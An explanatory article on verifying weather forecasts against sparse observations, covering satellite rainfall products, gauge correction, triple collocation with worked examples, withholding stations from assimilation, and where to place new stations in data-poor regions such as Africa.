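Many weather services also have official stations whose reports they don't exchange internationally. In 2014, ECMWF began collecting these data from its member and co-operating states, most of which are in Europe. Haiden and Duffy (2016), in *Use of high-density observations in precipitation verification*, found that the extra rain gauges reduced the noise in records of forecast skill and increased confidence in comparisons between model versions. The extra gauges are especially useful for heavy rain, which a sparse network often misses. They make European scores more precise but don't improve knowledge of forecasts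 in Africa.

These additions can even make a pooled score more misleading. If the dense region in the earlier two-model example had twice as many stations, model A's lead in the pooled RMSE would grow from 0.02 to 0.06 degrees.

### How satellites estimate rainfall

Satellites cover the places that gauges miss, but they don't measure rain at the ground. Infrared instruments measure the temperature of cloud tops. Very cold tops usually belong to tall storm clouds, so they are treated as a sign of rain below. Satellites that stay above one part of the Earth can take these measurements every few minutes. The method works less well for cold, high, thin clouds that produce no rain and for warm, low clouds that produce rain over coasts and mountains.

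Microwave instruments measure rain more directly because they detect the raindrops and ice inside a cloud. They fly on satellites in low orbits, and each satellite passes over a given place only a few times a day. A few satellites have also carried rain radars, which are better still but cover a narrow strip.

The rainfall data sets that verifiers use combine these measurements with gauges. Nath and colleagues describe how the three in their African study work.

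| Data set | Satellite input | How it uses gauges |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG (final version) | Microwave, adjusted to match satellite radar, with infrared in the gaps | Adjusts monthly totals |
| CHIRPS | Infrared, combined with a rainfall climatology | Blends in station reports |
| RFEv2 | Infrared and microwave | Blends in daily reports that countries exchange |

Nath and colleagues call the three data sets independent, but all of them use infrared data and gauges. All three could show rain under a cold cloud that produces none, and one faulty gauge could affect them all. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate measurements. It is still some evidence, because each data set uses a different processing method, and their disagreement over dry areas was informative.

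### What gauge correction costs

Correcting satellite rainfall estimates with gauges usually improves them where gauges are plentiful, but the same gauges can no longer test the corrected product because it already agrees with them. Where gauges are scarce, one gauge can affect the corrected estimates over a large area. Suppose 120 mm of rain falls on a district in a month and the satellite estimate is correct, but the district's only gauge is blocked for part of the month and records 80 mm. If the correction fully matches the gauge, the product shows 80 mm everywhere in the district, and a perfect forecast appears 50% too wet.

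A monthly correction also can't fix errors in the timing of rain within the month. *Composable multi-satellite precipitation estimation for evolving observing systems* (2026) compared two versions of IMERG with rain gauges. The early version, available within about four hours, had a CRPS of 0.312 mm. The final version, which arrives months later and includes the gauge correction, had a slightly worse CRPS of 0.321 mm. The final version may well have better monthly totals, but it isn't necessarily more accurate for verifying daily or hourly forecasts.

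IMERG's critical success index against the gauges fell from 0.38 at one end of the range of rain thresholds to 0.075 at the other. Swapping the forecast and the reference doesn't change this index, so forecasts that matched every gauge exactly would have scored as low as 0.075 against IMERG. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing gauges with satellite grid boxes, but a low score against satellite data is still weak evidence that a heavy-rain forecast was bad.

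The same paper presents a machine-learned method for estimating rainfall, trained on IMERG. Agreement with IMERG is therefore not a fully independent test, as the paper states, and it also uses gauges. Weather models trained on satellite rainfall have the same problem, as do models trained and scored on ERA5.

### Tests of satellite rainfall in Africa

Comparisons with African rain gauges have shown that the accuracy of satellite rainfall estimates varies greatly with the type of rain. *A new, long-term daily satellite-based rainfall dataset for operational monitoring in Africa* checked TAMSAT, an infrared product, against gauges in Mozambique, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, and against a dense network in south-west Niger. Infrared methods have done well in the Sahel, where large storm systems with cold tops bring most of the rain. Along the Nigerian coast and near the Cameroon highlands, sea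 breezes and mountains weaken the link between cloud-top temperature and rain that these methods rely on.

A new version of a rainfall product can be less accurate in some regions. *Dynamics and Model Representation of Two Contrasting Extreme Precipitation Events* (2025), a study of floods in the Sahel, used version 6 of IMERG because tests on the Guinea Coast had shown that version 7 underestimated short, intense bursts of rain more than version 6 did. Nath and colleagues used version 7, which could make accurate forecasts of such bursts appear too wet.

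River flow offers a check on rainfall estimates that doesn't depend on rain gauges, because a river collects rain from its whole basin. *River flow prediction in data scarce regions* compared the measured flow of ten rivers (four in Europe, three in South Africa and three in West Africa) with flow predicted from rainfall products. In West Africa, satellite products that also used soil moisture measurements gave better predictions than rain gauges did. This is encouraging for regions with few gauges, although three basins are a small sample. Tuning a river model to match measured flow can also mask a steady error in the rainfall data.

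Developers often have to test their methods where good reference data exist. *GPROF-IR* (2026), which presents an improved infrared method, tests single estimates in three land regions and over the ocean, but hourly and daily totals against radar data from the contiguous United States. Most verification in Africa needs daily totals, and the evidence for them comes from a country with far more radars.

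### Triple collocation

Verifiers can sometimes estimate the errors of a forecast, a satellite product and a gauge without knowing the truth. The method, triple collocation, needs three data sets *x*, *y* and *z* that measure the same quantity on the same scale, with independent errors that average zero. Then

error variance of x = mean of (x − y)(x − z)

The true value cancels in each difference, leaving only errors. Multiplying the differences gives the squared error of *x* and three products of different data sets' errors, which average to zero if the errors are independent. The table shows four weeks of rainfall in millimetres.

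| Week | Truth (unknown to the verifier) | Forecast x | Satellite y | Gauge z | (x − y)(x − z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 24 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 4 |

The last column has a mean of 9, so the forecast's estimated error is 3 mm. This is correct, because the forecast is 3 mm too high or too low every week. Exchanging the roles of the data sets gives 2 mm for the satellite and 1 mm for the gauge, which are also correct.

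These numbers work out exactly because the errors in the example cancel perfectly, but real errors don't, so the method needs many more cases in practice. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variances, an estimate of the gauge's error variance, which is 1, would have a standard error of about 0.7 after 100 independent weeks. Daily rain would need even more cases because most days are dry and a few storms dominate the average.

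Shared errors are a more serious problem because more data can't remove them. The next table shows what the method would estimate, on average, if two of the data sets had errors with a correlation of 0.5.

| Estimated error (mm) | All errors independent | Forecast and satellite share errors | Satellite and gauge share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Satellite | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
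| Gauge | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

If a model was trained on satellite rainfall, its forecasts and the satellite data both appear more accurate than they are, and the method attributes the difference to the gauge. The gauge's error then appears to be twice the satellite's when it is actually half. If gauges were used to correct the satellite data, the gauge appears perfect. Stronger correlations can make an estimated variance negative, which at least shows the verifier that something is wrong, but more moderate correlations give plausible but incorrect results.

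IMERG, CHIRPS and RFEv2 would therefore be a poor choice of three data sets. A better choice in Africa would be a physics-based forecast, a satellite product without gauge correction, and gauges that neither of them has used. The verifier would still have to put them on the same scale. Because a gauge measures only one point, the method would count most of the difference between that point and the grid box as gauge error, which is appropriate when scoring the forecast for the box.

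### Withholding stations from data assimilation

A forecasting centre can keep some stations out of data assimilation and use them as an independent reference. This matters most for analyses and very short forecasts, which would otherwise be scored against observations used to produce them. It also matters for systems that learn from station records. The benefit is much smaller for a five-day forecast by a physics-based model, because the observations used to verify it didn't exist when the forecast began.

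Withholding a station does more harm when fewer remain. By the same formula, 1/√(1 + n), withholding one of 100 stations raises the analysis error by about 0.5%, withholding one of two raises it by 22%, and withholding the only one raises it by 41%. Europe could therefore set aside hundreds of stations with little harm to its forecasts, while a country with two would make its analysis much worse to get one independent check. It would also make little sense for a centre to leave out a station that SOFF funded to improve forecasts.

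Centres can avoid this loss of forecast quality by withholding stations only from a second, experimental run while the operational system uses every station. They could leave out a different station each time until they had tested them all. The extra runs take computing time, and they test a slightly worse system than the operational one. In a country with two stations, each test would measure an analysis that used only one, so the estimated error would be about 22% too high in the simple case above.

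Some observations, such as many rain gauge readings and any reports that arrive too late for data assimilation, are independent without anyone having to withhold them. Sharing old records could therefore give a country with few stations a useful independent check on its forecasts without making them less accurate.

### Where to put one more station

An area-weighted score combines the average squared error in each region. If a region has a share *a* of the total area and *n* stations, and squared errors vary between its stations with a standard deviation *s*, it contributes a² × s² / n to the variance of the score. One more station reduces this by

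a² × s² / [n × (n + 1)]

The table compares four hypothetical regions.

| Region | Share of area | Stations | s | Benefit of one more station (dense region = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Large and sparse | 20% | 200 | 6 | 900 |
| Small, very sparse, varied errors | 5% | 20 | 6 | 5,400 |
| Small, very sparse, similar errors | 5% | 20 | 3 | 1,300 |

A new station reduces the variance of the global score most in the small region with 20 stations and varied errors, although the second region is four times its size. The reduction is thousands of times larger than for a new station in the dense region. The formula assumes that stations are independent, so the new station should also be well away from existing ones and in terrain that they don't represent. To compare two models, a verifier would replace *s* with the variation in the difference between the models'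 squared errors, which could change the best site.

A region with no stations needs more than one new station, because a single station could be in a place where forecasting is unusually easy or difficult, and nobody would know which. In an earlier example, a fifth of the land was unobserved, and its mean square error could be anywhere from 4 to 12. If every value in that range is equally likely and squared errors vary between sites with a standard deviation of 6, one station would reduce the uncertainty about the region's mean square error by only about 7%, and ten would reduce it by roughly 37%.

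The best site for a station that will contribute to a global verification score may not be the best site for improving forecasts. Ingleby (2021), in *The importance of additional surface-based observations in data-sparse regions*, notes that researchers have traced poor six-day forecasts over Europe back to errors over the tropical east Pacific or Canada. An instrument in the tropical east Pacific could improve European forecasts considerably but would add only one point for verification. Satellites already measure wind and waves over the sea, so the case for adding a station to verify wind forecasts is strongest on land.

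Reliability matters as much as position. If a station on a remote plateau works 30% of the time and one in a town works 90% of the time, the remote one is the better choice only if each of its reports is worth more than three times as much. Repairing a station that has stopped reporting may be better than building a new one. It may already have a building and trained staff, and if it has a long record, verifiers can use it for SEEPS and for climatological forecasts as soon as it starts reporting again.
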